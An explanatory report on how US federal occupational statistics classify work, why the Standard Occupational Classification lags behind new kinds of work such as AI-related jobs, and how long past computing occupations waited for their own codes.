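# Measuring AI's effects on work when official occupational categories are out of date

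## How do official statistics sort jobs into occupations and tasks?

Occupational statistics count workers by the kind of work they do. Governments use them to report employment and wages, plan training and project which jobs will grow, and researchers use them to study how technology changes work. In the United States, all federal statistical agencies must use the same list of occupations, the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets federal statistical standards, revises the SOC about once a decade. A separate Labor Department database, O\*NET, describes each occupation's tasks, skills and activities, and the department updates those descriptions unevenly.

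Artificial intelligence is hard for this system to track because it can change what people do within an occupation in months. Many studies of AI and employment start from O\*NET's task descriptions, estimate which tasks AI could perform and add up the results by occupation. But Beech (2026) reviewed the federal sources in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* and found that they cannot yet show conclusively whether or how AI is changing the US labor market. Part of the difficulty comes from how the agencies assign an occupation code to a person's work.

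### Jobs, occupations and tasks

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* defines a job as the set of work activities that one person performs. An occupation is a group of jobs whose holders all perform certain defining tasks. For example, federal statistics classify a hospital's "Coronary Care Unit Staff Nurse" under Registered Nurses (code 29-1141), along with nurses whose daily work is quite different. A task is a unit of work within an occupation, such as drafting a contract. The agencies count workers by occupation, but AI tends to affect individual tasks.

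The 2018 SOC has four levels: 23 major groups, 98 minor groups, 459 broad occupations and 867 detailed occupations. Each detailed occupation has a six-digit code that gives its place in the hierarchy. In the code for Animal Scientists, 19-1011, the first two digits stand for the major group Life, Physical, and Social Science Occupations. The third digit narrows this to Life Scientists (19-1000), and the fourth and fifth to Agricultural and Food Scientists (19-1010). The last digit separates animal scientists from food scientists (19-1012) and from soil and plant scientists (19-1013).

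Each detailed occupation also has a short definition. The one for animal scientists is research in the genetics, nutrition, reproduction, growth and development of domestic farm animals. Everyone in a detailed occupation must perform the duties in the definition's first sentence, and some definitions add duties that workers "may" perform. The definitions don't specify how long any duty takes. An animal scientist who hands all her data analysis to an AI system therefore keeps the same occupation code, and the change does not affect the count of animal scientists.

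### The rules for unfamiliar work

The SOC Policy Committee, an interagency body, recommends changes to the list, and OMB makes the final decision. The committee follows ten principles, and the agencies' coders follow six guidelines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Classification principles* lists both. Five of these rules largely determine how a new kind of work is classified.

The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) sorts jobs mainly by the work performed, and considers skills, education and training only in some cases. The committee that rebuilt the SOC in the 1990s rejected a system based on skills because it judged that the ability to identify and measure them consistently had not advanced far enough (Levine, Salmon and Weinberg, *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification system*, 1999). During the 2018 revision, 537 submissions asked for changes that included a new occupation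 for education researchers. The committee refused because it classifies researchers by their work, not their subject (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *SOC Responses*). By the same reasoning, working on or with AI would not in itself justify a new occupation code. The committee also declined to add an occupation for web administrators, because their work overlapped with that of five other occupations and the title meant different things at different employers. New AI job titles will probably meet the same objection about inconsistent meaning for as long as employers use them loosely.

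Work that fits no detailed occupation goes into a residual category, which has a code ending in 9 and a title ending in "All Other". A large one is 15-1299, Computer Occupations, All Other, defined as "All computer occupations not listed separately", with a list of exclusions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* puts 437,170 employees in it, with annual pay ranging from $49,690 at the tenth percentile to $174,300 at the ninetieth. O\*NET's page *Computer Occupations, All Other* has no task data because the workers have too little in common. O\*NET does list finer codes beneath the residual, including 15-1299.01 for web administrators, a group that the SOC committee declined to separate, but federal employment counts stop at the six-digit code. Growth in a residual category may reflect new work, but the count does not show what that work is.

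Many jobs mix activities from several occupations. Coders assign such a job to the occupation that requires the highest level of skill or, if the skill levels are about equal, to the one that takes the most time. The committee applied this guideline to childcare, so a childcare worker who also teaches counts as a teacher. The guideline can hide a large change in how people spend their working hours. A lawyer who once spent most of the week drafting, and now spends most of it checking drafts from a language model, is still counted as a lawyer.

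A further principle limits the list to occupations on which either the Bureau of Labor Statistics or the Census Bureau can collect and report data. There is no fixed minimum size, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that a small occupation may qualify if its members cluster in a few industries or places, while a larger one spread across the economy may not. The committee cited this principle when it rejected 19 requests for a category of denturists. People who check AI output could work in almost any industry, so they might not qualify even if there were many of them.

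The last of the five rules, continuity, is that the committee keeps data series comparable over time as far as possible. New occupations should link easily to the old list through a crosswalk, a table that matches the codes of one classification to those of another. Continuity was one of four principles that the committee cited when it withdrew its own proposal for a category of sustainability analysts. Without continuity, an analyst could not tell a fall in employment from a change of definition. But the rule also favors old boundaries when the work inside them is changing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that OMB, in its 2024 request for comments on the next revision, planned for 2028, stated its intention to retain the 2018 principles and guidelines. Proposals for AI-related occupations therefore face much the same tests.

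### What the surveys record

Most of what is known about who works in each occupation comes from two household surveys. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the source of the official unemployment rate, reaches roughly 60,000 households every month, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts*. The American Community Survey (ACS) is published yearly and has more geographic detail. Both surveys cover the self-employed and record age, sex, race and education.

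Respondents to these surveys describe their work in their own words. Clerical coders, with the help of an automatic coding program, match the answers to an index of more than 30,000 job titles. In an example from Laughlin, Beckhusen and colleagues (2019), *Implementing the 2018 Standard Occupational Classification System into Census Surveys*, a respondent writes "Web designer" and "Develop websites", and the coder assigns Census code 1032, Web and Digital Interface Designers. The Census Bureau updates the index every year, so it can add a new job title quickly, but the title has to go under an existing code until the next revision of the classification.

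Household surveys record less occupational detail than employer surveys, partly because the answers are short and coders usually cannot ask the respondent a follow-up question. Levine, Salmon and Weinberg noted that in the 1990s the employer survey could separate drivers of heavy trucks from drivers of light ones, but the household surveys could not. Sample size and confidentiality also limit the detail. The Census Bureau uses a condensed version of the SOC with 570 occupations (Beckhusen 2020, *Recent Changes in the Census Industry and Occupation Classification Systems*). In the public files of individual ACS records, it also merges any occupation that represents fewer than 10,000 people nationally.

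The employer survey, Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), has about 830 occupational categories. Employers report on their workers' duties, and coders can often contact them again. The survey favors detail over speed. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note*, the May 2025 estimates use a sample of about 1.1 million establishments, in six half-yearly panels. The oldest panel dates from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. About a third of the sampled establishments did not respond. Statisticians model the mix of occupations at these establishments, and at all those outside the sample, from similar employers that did respond, usually ten. Brookings' *Measuring a dynamic economy* warns that the series is not reliable for analysis over time. The survey also omits the self-employed, private households and most of agriculture.

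None of these three surveys measures how workers divide their hours among tasks, so analysts turn to O\*NET, which has more than 900 occupational profiles. Beech reports an average sample of only 71 observations per occupation, and some of the data date back to 2006. O\*NET describes what people in an occupation typically do, but it does not count how many of them have stopped doing a particular task.

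### One worker, from title to code

Suppose an insurance company employs Ruth as an "AI response evaluator". A language model drafts the company's letters to customers about their claims. Ruth spends 25 hours a week scoring the drafts against a checklist and rewriting the bad ones, and another five reporting recurring faults to the software team. She spends the remaining ten hours deciding difficult claims, which was her whole job until last year.

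If the CPS reaches Ruth's household, the record of her work might consist of "AI evaluator" and "checks AI letters", without her hours, the claims or the fault reports. A coder then looks for the title in the index. If it is not there, the coder uses the short description and details such as Ruth's industry and education. The coder could reasonably pick software testers, claims adjusters or the residual computer category, and another coder might well pick a different one.

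Ruth's employer can tell the OEWS much more, but she must still be given a single code. If deciding claims is the most skilled part of her job, she counts as a claims adjuster, even though it takes only ten of her forty hours, and her code is the same as before the company installed the model. If finding faults in software ranks higher, she becomes a Software Quality Assurance Analyst and Tester, 15-1253. The count then shows one adjuster fewer and one tester more, which is more accurate but doesn't explain the change. If neither definition fits, she is counted in the residual category Computer Occupations, All Other.

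An analyst could not tell from any of the three codes that Ruth evaluates AI output. O\*NET would not help, because it lists the typical worker's tasks for adjusters and testers and lists no tasks for the residual code. If the insurer had hired Ruth as a freelancer, the OEWS would not have counted her.

### Where a task can go

Ruth's former task of writing letters is an example of task relocation, in which a task moves from one kind of worker to a machine, to another occupation or out of paid employment. The insurer's letters could move in any of these ways, and each would leave different evidence. Relocation often also creates a new task in the same job, such as checking the machine's output. When an occupation's tasks change but its title and code stay the same, this is called within-occupation change.

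| Destination | Example at the insurer | Effect on official counts |
|---|---|---|
| A machine | The model writes letters that adjusters used to write | None, unless the insurer then employs fewer adjusters |
| Another occupation | Software testers take over the review of letters | A shift between codes, if the insurer hires testers and cuts adjusters |
| A new task in the same job | Adjusters check drafts where they once wrote them | None |
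| Work outside the payroll | Freelancers review the drafts, or customers settle queries themselves with a chatbot | Freelancers drop out of the employer survey but remain in household surveys; the customers' unpaid effort appears in neither |

The last row covers both freelancers and customers who do the work for nothing. The SOC includes only work for pay or profit, so it excludes the customers but covers the freelancers, whom the employer survey leaves out. The number of adjusters could fall through the first, second or fourth route, or because of a bad year for insurance, and the count alone would not show which.

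### The four stages of classification lag

Relocated tasks sometimes gather into a distinct kind of work that eventually gets its own code. The classification lag is the time from the appearance of that work to the first official data under the new code. It has four stages, and different bodies control them:

1. Recognition lasts from the first appearance of the work until the SOC committee accepts it as distinct and proposes a category.
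2. Adoption of a code lasts from that proposal until OMB publishes the final list.
3. Use in surveys lasts until a given survey starts to code its answers with the new list.
4. First published data lasts until an agency releases a figure for that occupation alone.

Recognition is the hardest stage to assign a date to, because a new kind of work has no official start date. The later stages have recorded dates. For the 2018 revision, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists the first call for comments in May 2014, the committee's published recommendations in July 2016 and OMB's final list in November 2017.

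Surveys then adopted the new codes at different times. The ACS began using them with its 2018 data. In the CPS files that the Economic Policy Institute distributes, they begin only in January 2020, according to EPI's *occ18*. For an international survey of adult skills, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2018 SOC Implementation Schedule* lists first use in 2021 and first data in 2023. Even a survey that has switched to the new codes may not publish every new occupation separately. The employer estimates for May 2019, eighteen months after OMB gave data scientists a code, still have no separate figure for them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Mathematical Occupations* includes them in a single line for "Data Scientists and Mathematical Science Occupations, All Other".

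## How has the US occupation list been revised, and how long did each revision take?

Before 1977, the census authorities drew up a new list of occupations for each decennial census, and other federal agencies kept their own lists. The SOC dates from 1977, and OMB has since revised it four times, in 1980, 2000, 2010 and 2018. OMB announced the current ten-year revision cycle only in 2009. The cycle began with the 2018 revision, and the next revision is due in 2028.

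### The census lists

Census marshals first asked people for their occupation in 1850. In 1820 and 1840 they had asked only how many people worked in broad sectors such as agriculture and commerce. The 1850 question covered free males over 15, and the published results had 322 headings (323 according to Meyer's 2009 paper *Who had an occupation?*). Levine, Salmon and Weinberg reprint the full list, which includes daguerreotypists (early photographers), lightning-rod makers and makers of saleratus, or baking soda. In 1860, when the question also covered free women, the number of headings rose to 584. These early lists were tallies of what people called themselves, and similar occupations sometimes appeared under separate headings.

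Officials first sorted the answers into a classification in 1870. Meyer counts 338 occupations in it that year, 265 in 1880, 218 in 1890 and 140 in 1900. By this count, the list shrank by more than half while railroads, factories and electric power changed a great deal of American work. The count is rough, because the census office specified 475 occupations for 1900 and published data on 303. Meyer's figure of 140 probably leaves out the many occupations that the office subdivided by industry. The number then stayed between 213 and 224 from 1910 to 1940, and reached 441 in 1970 and 504 in 1980.

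Some of these changes came from the views of the officials in charge. Francis Walker, who ran the 1870 and 1880 censuses, thought that an occupation category should show the sector in which a person worked. Until 1930 the census placed each occupation under the industry that employed most of its members. In 1910 enumerators began to ask about the employer's industry in a separate question, so the occupation question could focus on the worker's own tasks.

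Alba Edwards, who ran the occupational statistics from 1910 to 1940, wanted the categories to show skill. He had no direct data on skill, so he sometimes inferred it from the people who did the work. Meyer quotes him admitting that he classed certain technically skilled occupations as semiskilled because enumerators had found so many children, young persons and women in them.

In 1938 the American Statistical Association and the Central Statistical Board, a federal coordinating body, appointed a committee to create a standard list of occupations. The committee grouped occupations by similarity of work, education, skill and social standing, and gave little weight to industry. The Labor Department used this scheme in 1939 for the first edition of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT), its catalogue of job descriptions. The Census Bureau used a modified version with 11 major groups in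 1940.

### Conversion tables and the first standard list

The government began a monthly labor force survey in 1942, and the US Employment Service, which matched workers with jobs, needed occupational statistics for its own work. It produced a *Convertibility List of Occupations with Conversion Tables* to link its figures to those of the 1940 census. This early crosswalk connected the two agencies' occupation lists as they stood at one date, but the lists could still diverge as each agency made its own changes.

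In 1965 the Bureau of the Budget, OMB's predecessor, asked 28 agencies whether they wanted a standard list of occupations like the existing one for industries. The Labor Department published the third edition of the DOT that year, and by then its detailed job descriptions were hard to link to any survey. An interagency committee first met in 1966. Some of its early work went into the 1970 census, which grouped professional occupations by field instead of listing them alphabetically as the previous census had. The SOC came out in 1977, twelve years after the inquiry, with 662 detailed occupations. OMB reissued it in 1980 with 664, in time for that year's census.

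### Why the 1980 list stood

The agencies had agreed to maintain and update the SOC, but they did not revise it again until the 1990s. Levine, Salmon and Weinberg, who worked for two of the agencies involved, give three reasons: each program wanted to protect its own historical series, federal money was short, and no clear directive required anyone to keep the systems comparable.

These causes probably reinforced one another. The Census Bureau based its 1980 and 1990 occupation lists on the SOC, but few other programs used it. The employer survey, then called Occupational Employment Statistics, had its own list of nearly 800 occupations, the household surveys used about 500, and the DOT described more than 12,000 jobs. Without a directive, an agency had little reason to be the first to switch to the SOC. It would have broken its own data series and had to pay for the conversion, while most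 of the benefit would have gone to people who wanted to combine data from different agencies.

Because of the delay, those analysts could combine the Current Population Survey with the employer survey only for occupations that seemed to be defined the same way in both. The first recorded workers' education, and the second gave better estimates of their number. Each agency had kept its own figures comparable over time, which made them harder to compare with other agencies' figures.

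### The overhaul of 1994 to 1998

Several developments in the early 1990s created pressure for a new occupation list. The Bureau of Labor Statistics held an international conference on occupational classification, and in 1993 an advisory panel recommended substantial changes to the DOT. In 1992, OMB had set up a committee to reconsider the industry classification, which dated from the 1930s and did not cover newer information and health services well. The North American Free Trade Agreement then created a need for industry statistics that matched those of Canada and Mexico. The committee's work produced the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) and gave OMB a model for rebuilding the occupation list.

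OMB chartered the SOC revision committee in October 1994. In February 1995 the committee asked for public comment on four possible foundations for the new list:

- the type of work performed, which was the basis of the 1980 SOC;
- the International Standard Classification of Occupations, which many other countries use;
- a system based on skills, as the DOT panel had recommended;
- a system based on an economic concept, as in the new industry classification.

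The committee kept the type of work as its main criterion, with some allowance for skills. It considered the international list too inflexible for US needs, and thought an economic system would give employers and workers too little practical guidance. Before the committee rejected the skills option, the Census Bureau tested suitable questions in a 1995 survey, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics built a prototype that grouped jobs by skill level.

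Six work groups then drafted the occupations. Five started from the employer survey's existing list, partly to preserve some comparability and partly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which was leading much of the work, could move faster with its own categories. The sixth dealt with military jobs. The committee published its proposal in July 1997, considered more than 200 comments and submitted a revised structure, which came out in August 1998 and later had minor changes. Levine, Salmon and Weinberg call the result the 1998 SOC, but it is now known as the 2000 SOC because OMB names each version after the year agencies are supposed to start using it.

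The August 1998 version had 822 detailed occupations and the final one had 821, up from 664 in 1980. Much of the growth was in professional and technical work. The committee added computer software engineers, environmental engineers, multimedia artists and forensic science technicians. It gave separate codes to six kinds of designer, including fashion and floral, and split social scientists into more categories. New service occupations included massage therapists, fitness trainers and several casino jobs.

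The committee mostly merged categories of factory and office work. It combined various printing machine operators into one occupation and consolidated the operators of office machines. It also merged the workers who set up production machines with those who ran them, because many factories now employed one person to do both. It added a few production codes, including ones for semiconductor processors and for team assemblers, who can each do most of their team's work. Production jobs fell from more than two in five of the occupations listed in the 1900 census to about one in six in the 2000 SOC.

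The merger of setters and operators is an example of task relocation. Operators had taken over machine setup from specialists, so the committee combined the two occupations. The new code described factory work more accurately, but analysts could no longer use it to measure how many factories still kept the two jobs separate, or how fast the rest had combined them. A future committee could also merge two office occupations that AI has made hard to tell apart, and the counts would then no longer distinguish the occupations between which the task had moved.

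For the first time, OMB also required all major federal sources of occupational data to use the SOC, a directive that had been missing since 1980. The employer survey adopted the new list in 1999. Under the schedule in Levine, Salmon and Weinberg's article, the first employer data were due in early 2001, results from the 2000 census in 2002 and results from the Current Population Survey in 2003. The Bureau of Labor Statistics planned its first employment projections on the new basis for late 2003, nine years after OMB had chartered the committee.

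The break with earlier data was large. Only about 400 of the new occupations matched the employer survey's old ones, either one to one or through simple mergers, and even these had slightly different definitions. Comparability was not the committee's main concern, though it counted for much more in the next two revisions.

### The revisions of 2010 and 2018

In 2005, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) made the SOC Policy Committee a standing body, and the committee began planning the next revision. According to OMB's *2010 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2009), OMB first requested comments in May 2006, published a proposal in May 2008 and issued the final list in January 2009, for use from January 2010. The new list had 840 detailed occupations, a net gain of 19. More than 400 were identical to those of 2000 and over 300 others had only editorial changes, so about four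 in five kept the same coverage.

In the final months of that revision, after receiving more than 1,200 comments on the proposal, the committee dropped a planned occupation for web technicians and added one for computer network architects. It also added wind turbine service technicians and solar photovoltaic installers. Coders had been placing the solar installers in several occupations, including heating mechanics and a residual category. A committee's first proposal can therefore change a good deal before OMB adopts it, and people who missed the first round of comments can still affect the result.

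The 2018 revision followed the same procedure on a larger scale. According to the Federal Register's *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System* (2017), about 300 comments arrived after the first notice and more than 6,300 after the second. Many overlapped, and the committee identified about 223 separate issues in the second batch. The committee does not treat the number of comments as a reason to act. OMB accepted all but one of the committee's recommendations, renaming police, fire and ambulance dispatchers "Public Safety Telecommunicators" against the committee's advice.

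The 2018 list has 70 new detailed occupations, including data scientists, but only 27 more than the previous list, because 43 old ones disappeared as the committee divided, merged or redefined them. Another 472 did not change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics names computing and healthcare as areas with especially significant revisions. The 2018 revision also made continuity a formal classification principle.

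### How far technology explains the revisions

Technology has affected which occupations are on the list. The census added six occupations connected with motor vehicles in 1910, when Americans had registered nearly half a million cars, and the 2000 SOC had about a dozen computer occupations. Whole revisions are much harder to tie to particular inventions, and none corresponds to the telephone or the semiconductor. The Census Bureau received the first commercial electronic computer in 1951 but did not give programmers their own category until 1970. The SOC was not revised between 1980 and the mid-1990s, while personal computers were spreading through offices.

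Many changes had other causes. Much of the business and financial group exists because large organizations grew. The group had 30 occupations in the 2000 SOC, and only one of them, accountants and auditors, was listed in the 1900 census. Job losses in the car and textile industries in the 1950s led Congress to pass a training law in 1962. The law required detailed data on the demand for workers, which led to the employer survey. Casino jobs received codes in the 1990s because they had multiplied in several states.

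Recent revisions have followed an administrative calendar. Revisions to the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) take effect in years ending in 2 and 7, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wants the occupation list to change the following year, so that surveys using both can switch to the new versions together. In its January 2009 notice, OMB announced a revision for 2018 and another every ten years after that. This effectively set the 2028 date almost fourteen years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. New technology can affect which occupations the committee discusses, but judging by past revisions, it does not make the discussion happen sooner.

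### The 2028 revision so far

The committee turned to the 2028 list in December 2023. The Office of Management and Budget opened the formal process on June 12, 2024, with a notice titled *Statistical Policy Directive No. 10 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2024), and accepted comments until August 12. It proposed to keep the 2018 principles, coding guidelines and 23 major groups unchanged, citing "a strong user preference for time series continuity" as the reason for keeping the major groups. It asked for views on dispatchers and on a possible new occupation for care workers, two subjects that Congress had raised. It also asked whether to combine production occupations with similar duties, which would continue the mergers of the 1990s.

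The notice does not mention AI, although ChatGPT had been available for a year and a half. But OMB invited proposals to add or divide occupations where changes in the economy, technology or business practices had affected how employers structure work, and asked whether the tools and technologies named in existing definitions were up to date. A professional association could therefore have proposed an occupation for people who evaluate AI output, if it could describe their duties and show that these differed from those of existing occupations.

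The next step is a second notice with the committee's initial recommendations, followed by another round of comments. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* contains a tentative schedule:

1. The committee reviews comments, does its own research and sends initial recommendations to OMB, through 2025.
2. OMB publishes the recommendations in the second notice, with the date "TBD".
3. OMB announces the final structure, codes and titles in 2027.
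4. Federal agencies start to use the new list in 2028.

In September 2025 the committee was still reviewing the first round of comments, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System Update* (2025). The second notice does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, so it is unknown whether the committee will recommend any occupation for AI-related work.

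The wait for a proposed 2028 list is already longer than in any of the last three revisions. Almost 30 months have passed since the first notice, compared with 28 months from first notice to proposal in the 1990s, 24 for the 2010 list and 26 for the 2018 list. In those revisions, the stage from proposal to final list took 13, 8 and 16 months. If OMB published the 2028 proposal in January 2027 and the final stage again took 8 to 16 months, the list would arrive between September 2027 and May 2028. The Bureau of Labor Statistics originally aimed for spring 2027, which would now require a much faster final stage than in any of the three earlier revisions.

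Agencies could still start using the new list in 2028 even if it is issued late. OMB issued the 2018 list five weeks before the first year it applied to, and the American Community Survey still used it for that year's data. But a short interval leaves little time to prepare coders, job-title indexes and crosswalks, so some surveys might start later. The new list will break some data series, as earlier ones did.

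If OMB keeps to its plan, work that emerges too late for the 2028 list would stay under existing codes until 2038.

### Continuity against currency

The agencies have a reasonable case for this pace. Continuity matters to most users of the statistics, and frequent redefinition can leave later researchers with a lot of work. Census officials redrew the categories every decade, so Matthew Sobek and the IPUMS project, which prepares old census records for research, had to match the jobs reported from 1850 to 2000 to the categories of 1950. Such a conversion loses some of the detail in each year's own list. Meyer reports that academics still use the 1950 system widely.

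New occupations are also hard to recognize early. Many groups of jobs that labor market specialists identified as "new and emerging" never grew much. Specialists have also missed important ones. In the 1950s, it was not obvious that computers would ever employ many people. If the committee had to give codes to AI job titles this year, it could easily choose some that employers will have abandoned by 2030. A code for a job that disappears leaves a tiny category that surveys can barely measure, and removing it causes another break in the data series.

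Coordination takes time as well. The committee has members from 18 federal agencies and components. For each revision, survey staff must rewrite their coding instructions and produce crosswalks. The programs also depend on one another's data. For instance, the employment projections use the employer survey's data on each industry's mix of occupations.

These arguments support caution about each change more strongly than they support a ten-year interval. NAICS, which serves three countries, is revised every five years. A 2023 revision of the occupation list would have met two of OMB's conditions for a convenient date, because that year followed a NAICS revision and began a new five-year set of American Community Survey data. It would have lacked a third advantage that OMB had mentioned for 2018, a five-year set with a decennial census in the middle. The 2010 revision left the coverage of about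 four in five occupations unchanged, so smaller and more frequent revisions could leave most series intact. They would cost more, because every survey would have to convert twice a decade.

Postponing a revision does not guarantee continuity. After 1980, the common list stayed the same for almost two decades, but agencies kept using different systems and their data became hard to combine. OMB now requires all agencies to use the SOC, which prevents another open split among them. Researchers and companies can still make their own lists of AI occupations, however, and results based on those lists may be just as hard to compare.

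An agency can already ease this conflict by adding digits after a six-digit code to separate groups within an occupation, then combining the groups to continue the old series. Levine, Salmon and Weinberg give the example of secondary school teachers (25-3031), whom an agency could divide by subject, using 25-3031.1 for science teachers. An agency could use the same method to separate software testers who evaluate AI output from other testers, without waiting for 2028 or changing the total. However, household surveys often cannot support more detail because they collect short answers from limited samples. Finer codes would need larger samples or better questions, which would cost more, and money was also short in the 1980s.

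### Intervals and durations

OMB has never taken more than about a year and a half to issue the list after the committee published a proposal. Most of the delay in adding a new kind of work comes earlier, before a revision begins and while the committee is reaching a recommendation. For work that emerged in 2017, just too late for the 2018 list, the delay will be eleven years by the time agencies start to use the next one.

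The durations in the table are less certain than the publication dates because preparatory work has no clear beginning. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that the 2018 revision took more than five years, but the final list came only three and a half years after the first notice. In the table, the 2000 SOC revision ends with the August 1998 list.

| SOC version | Years since previous version | Start of work | First notice to proposal | Proposal to list | Whole process | Detailed occupations |
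|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | None before it | 1965 | No comparable notice | No comparable notice | About 12 years | 662 |
| 1980 | 3 | After the 1977 issue | No comparable notice | No comparable notice | At most 3 years | 664 |
| 2000 | 20 | October 1994 | 28 months | 13 months | 3 years 10 months | 821 |
| 2010 | 10 | 2005 | 24 months | 8 months | 3 to 4 years | 840 |
| 2018 | 8 | Before the May 2014 notice | 26 months | 16 months | More than 5 years | 867 |
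| 2028 | 10 | December 2023 | Almost 30 months by early December 2026, apparently still without a proposal | Not yet begun | 3 to 4 years if OMB finishes in 2027 | Not yet decided |

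## How long does a new kind of work wait for its own category?

Five computing occupations in the United States went 14 to 33 years without their own official employment figure, with a median of about 20 years. They are computer programmers, systems analysts, software engineers, web developers and data scientists. For the three most recent, most of that time passed before any committee proposed a category. The time between the creation of a code and its first published figure has also grown.

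### Five computing occupations

No agency records when a kind of work begins, and people often do the work before it has a settled title. The start dates used here come from well-known events in the history of computing. They are less certain than the dates of the codes, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

Programmers and systems analysts received codes at the same time. The 1970 census list in IPUMS's *1970 Occupation Codes* has computer programmers as 003, systems analysts as 004 and other computer specialists as 005. By then programming was a well-established occupation. The sample of 1970 census records in IPUMS's *Codes and Frequencies* contains 1,692 programmers and 639 architects. The Current Population Survey (CPS) used the 1970 census codes from 1972 to 1982, according to IPUMS's *Occupation Codes*.

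Levine, Salmon and Weinberg list computer software engineers among the new occupations in the 1998 revision. Web developers came next, in the list that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in January 2009. The committee had first proposed a broad occupation called "Software and Web Developers and Computer Analysts", which OMB split in two after public comment. Data scientists followed in November 2017.

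In the table below, the wait for programmers and systems analysts ends in 1973, to allow time for the Census Bureau to print its detailed national results. For the other three, the wait ends with the first employer-survey estimates based fully on the new list. The 2001 date for software engineers is the scheduled date.

| Occupation | Event taken as the start | Code issued | First figure published | Years from start to code | Years from code to figure | Total lag in years |
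|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 1951: first commercial computer delivered | 1970 | By 1973 | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Computer systems analysts | 1959: Labor Department booklet on data-processing jobs | 1970 | By 1973 | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Computer software engineers | 1968: NATO conference on software engineering | 1998 | 2001 | 30 | 3 | 33 |
| Web developers | 1993: Mosaic, the first widely used graphical web browser | 2009 | 2013 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
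| Data scientists | 2008: teams at LinkedIn and Facebook adopt the title | 2017 | 2022 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| **Median** | | | | **16** | **3** | **20** |

Earlier start dates are defensible for four of the five occupations. Programmers were at work on ENIAC, a US Army computer, in 1945. Systems analysts could share the 1951 date, and the Web opened to the public in 1991. The National Science Board, a federal advisory body, used the term "data scientists" in 2005, although it included librarians and archivists. These dates give waits of 17 to 33 years, with a median of 22. A figure for web developers appeared in household surveys a year or so before it appeared in the employer survey, and using that earlier figure would lower the median in the table to about 19. The typical wait was around two decades under any of these choices.

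A more serious weakness of the sample is that all five occupations eventually got a code. Web administrators, whom the committee turned down in the 2018 revision, still don't have one. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up* reports that biomechatronics technicians, who maintain the automated equipment in drug factories, also have no SOC code, and that government data would place them among machinery mechanics or engineers. Using online career profiles, Brookings estimates that the number of people maintaining machines in pharmaceutical manufacturing grew from roughly 26,000 in 2008 to 57,000 in 2025. If such cases are common, the median wait for all new work that lasts, including work still without a code, must be longer than 20 years. All five occupations are also in computing, so they may be a poor guide to new work in care, sales or manufacturing.

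A code can also change or disappear after it is introduced. In 1970 programmers and systems analysts were listed side by side under "Computer specialists". IPUMS's *1980 Occupation Codes* puts systems analysts with mathematicians and other scientists, and programmers with technicians. By January 2003 the Census Bureau's *Occupation Classification* had combined systems analysts with computer scientists in a single household-survey code. A researcher who wants a continuous series for systems analysts therefore has to work around at least two breaks. It is also hard to extend the series back before 1970, because the Census Bureau's *1970 Occupation and Industry Classification Systems* warns that the 1970 categories are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

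### Where the time went

The table roughly divides the classification lag into its four stages for the three occupations that entered through SOC revisions. It assumes the committee recognized each occupation in its first published proposal. If the committee added one later, the recognition stage was longer and the adoption stage shorter, but the total lag is the same.

| Stage | Software engineers | Web developers | Data scientists |
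|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition: start of the work to the committee's proposal | About 29 years | About 15 years | About 8 years |
| Adoption: proposal to OMB's final list | 13 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| Use: final list to the first employer survey coded with it | About 14 months | About 10 months | 12 months |
| Data: first such survey to a published figure | A little over 1 year | Almost 3½ years | Almost 3½ years |

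Recognition accounted for about nine-tenths of the wait for software engineers and less than three-fifths for data scientists. Part of the improvement came from OMB revising the list more often. Software engineers could not get a code while the 1980 list was in effect. Web developers and data scientists each missed one list and entered the next.

The last stage, from code to figure, moved in the opposite direction. Of the five occupations, data scientists had the shortest wait for a code but the longest wait after that for a figure. The design of the employer survey caused this longer wait.

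### Why the first clean estimate takes three years

Each annual estimate from the employer survey pools six half-yearly panels, or three years of data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says in its technical notes for May 2021 that each panel contains roughly 179,000 to 187,000 establishments. When the bureau adopts a new occupation list, the older panels still use the old codes.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Implementing the 2018 SOC in the OEWS program* describes how the program phased in the 2018 list. Coders first used it for the November 2018 panel. The May 2019 estimates combined two panels coded with the 2018 list and four coded with the 2010 list. The May 2020 estimates combined four panels coded with the 2018 list and two coded with the 2010 list. The May 2021 estimates, due in spring 2022, were the first to use only the 2018 codes.

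The May 2019 estimates have no separate figure for data scientists because they were coded separately in only two of the six panels. The other four panels were coded using the 2010 list, which had no category for data scientists, though employers in those panels may well have had some on staff. During the changeover, the bureau published a hybrid list with combined categories in which data from either kind of panel could be placed.

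The Bureau of Labor Statistics planned the delay. In August 2018, before the first panel went out with the new codes, it had already named May 2021 as the reference date for full implementation. The bureau's history of the survey, *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, describes the same pattern for the 2010 list, with hybrid estimates in May 2010 and May 2011 and the first non-hybrid ones in May 2012. It records no hybrid period in 1999, when the survey first adopted the SOC. The lack of a hybrid period explains why software engineers waited less time for a figure than the two later occupations.

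The six panels together cover about 57 percent of US employment, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics says that pooling all three years greatly reduces sampling error. Sampling error falls roughly with the square root of the sample size, so an estimate from two panels would have about 1.7 times the error of an estimate from six, and an estimate from four panels about 1.2 times. Those errors could make figures for a small occupation in one city useless, but many users would probably accept them in a national count of a fast-growing occupation if it came two years earlier. The bureau could publish such early counts as experimental estimates and keep the pooled series as the official one.

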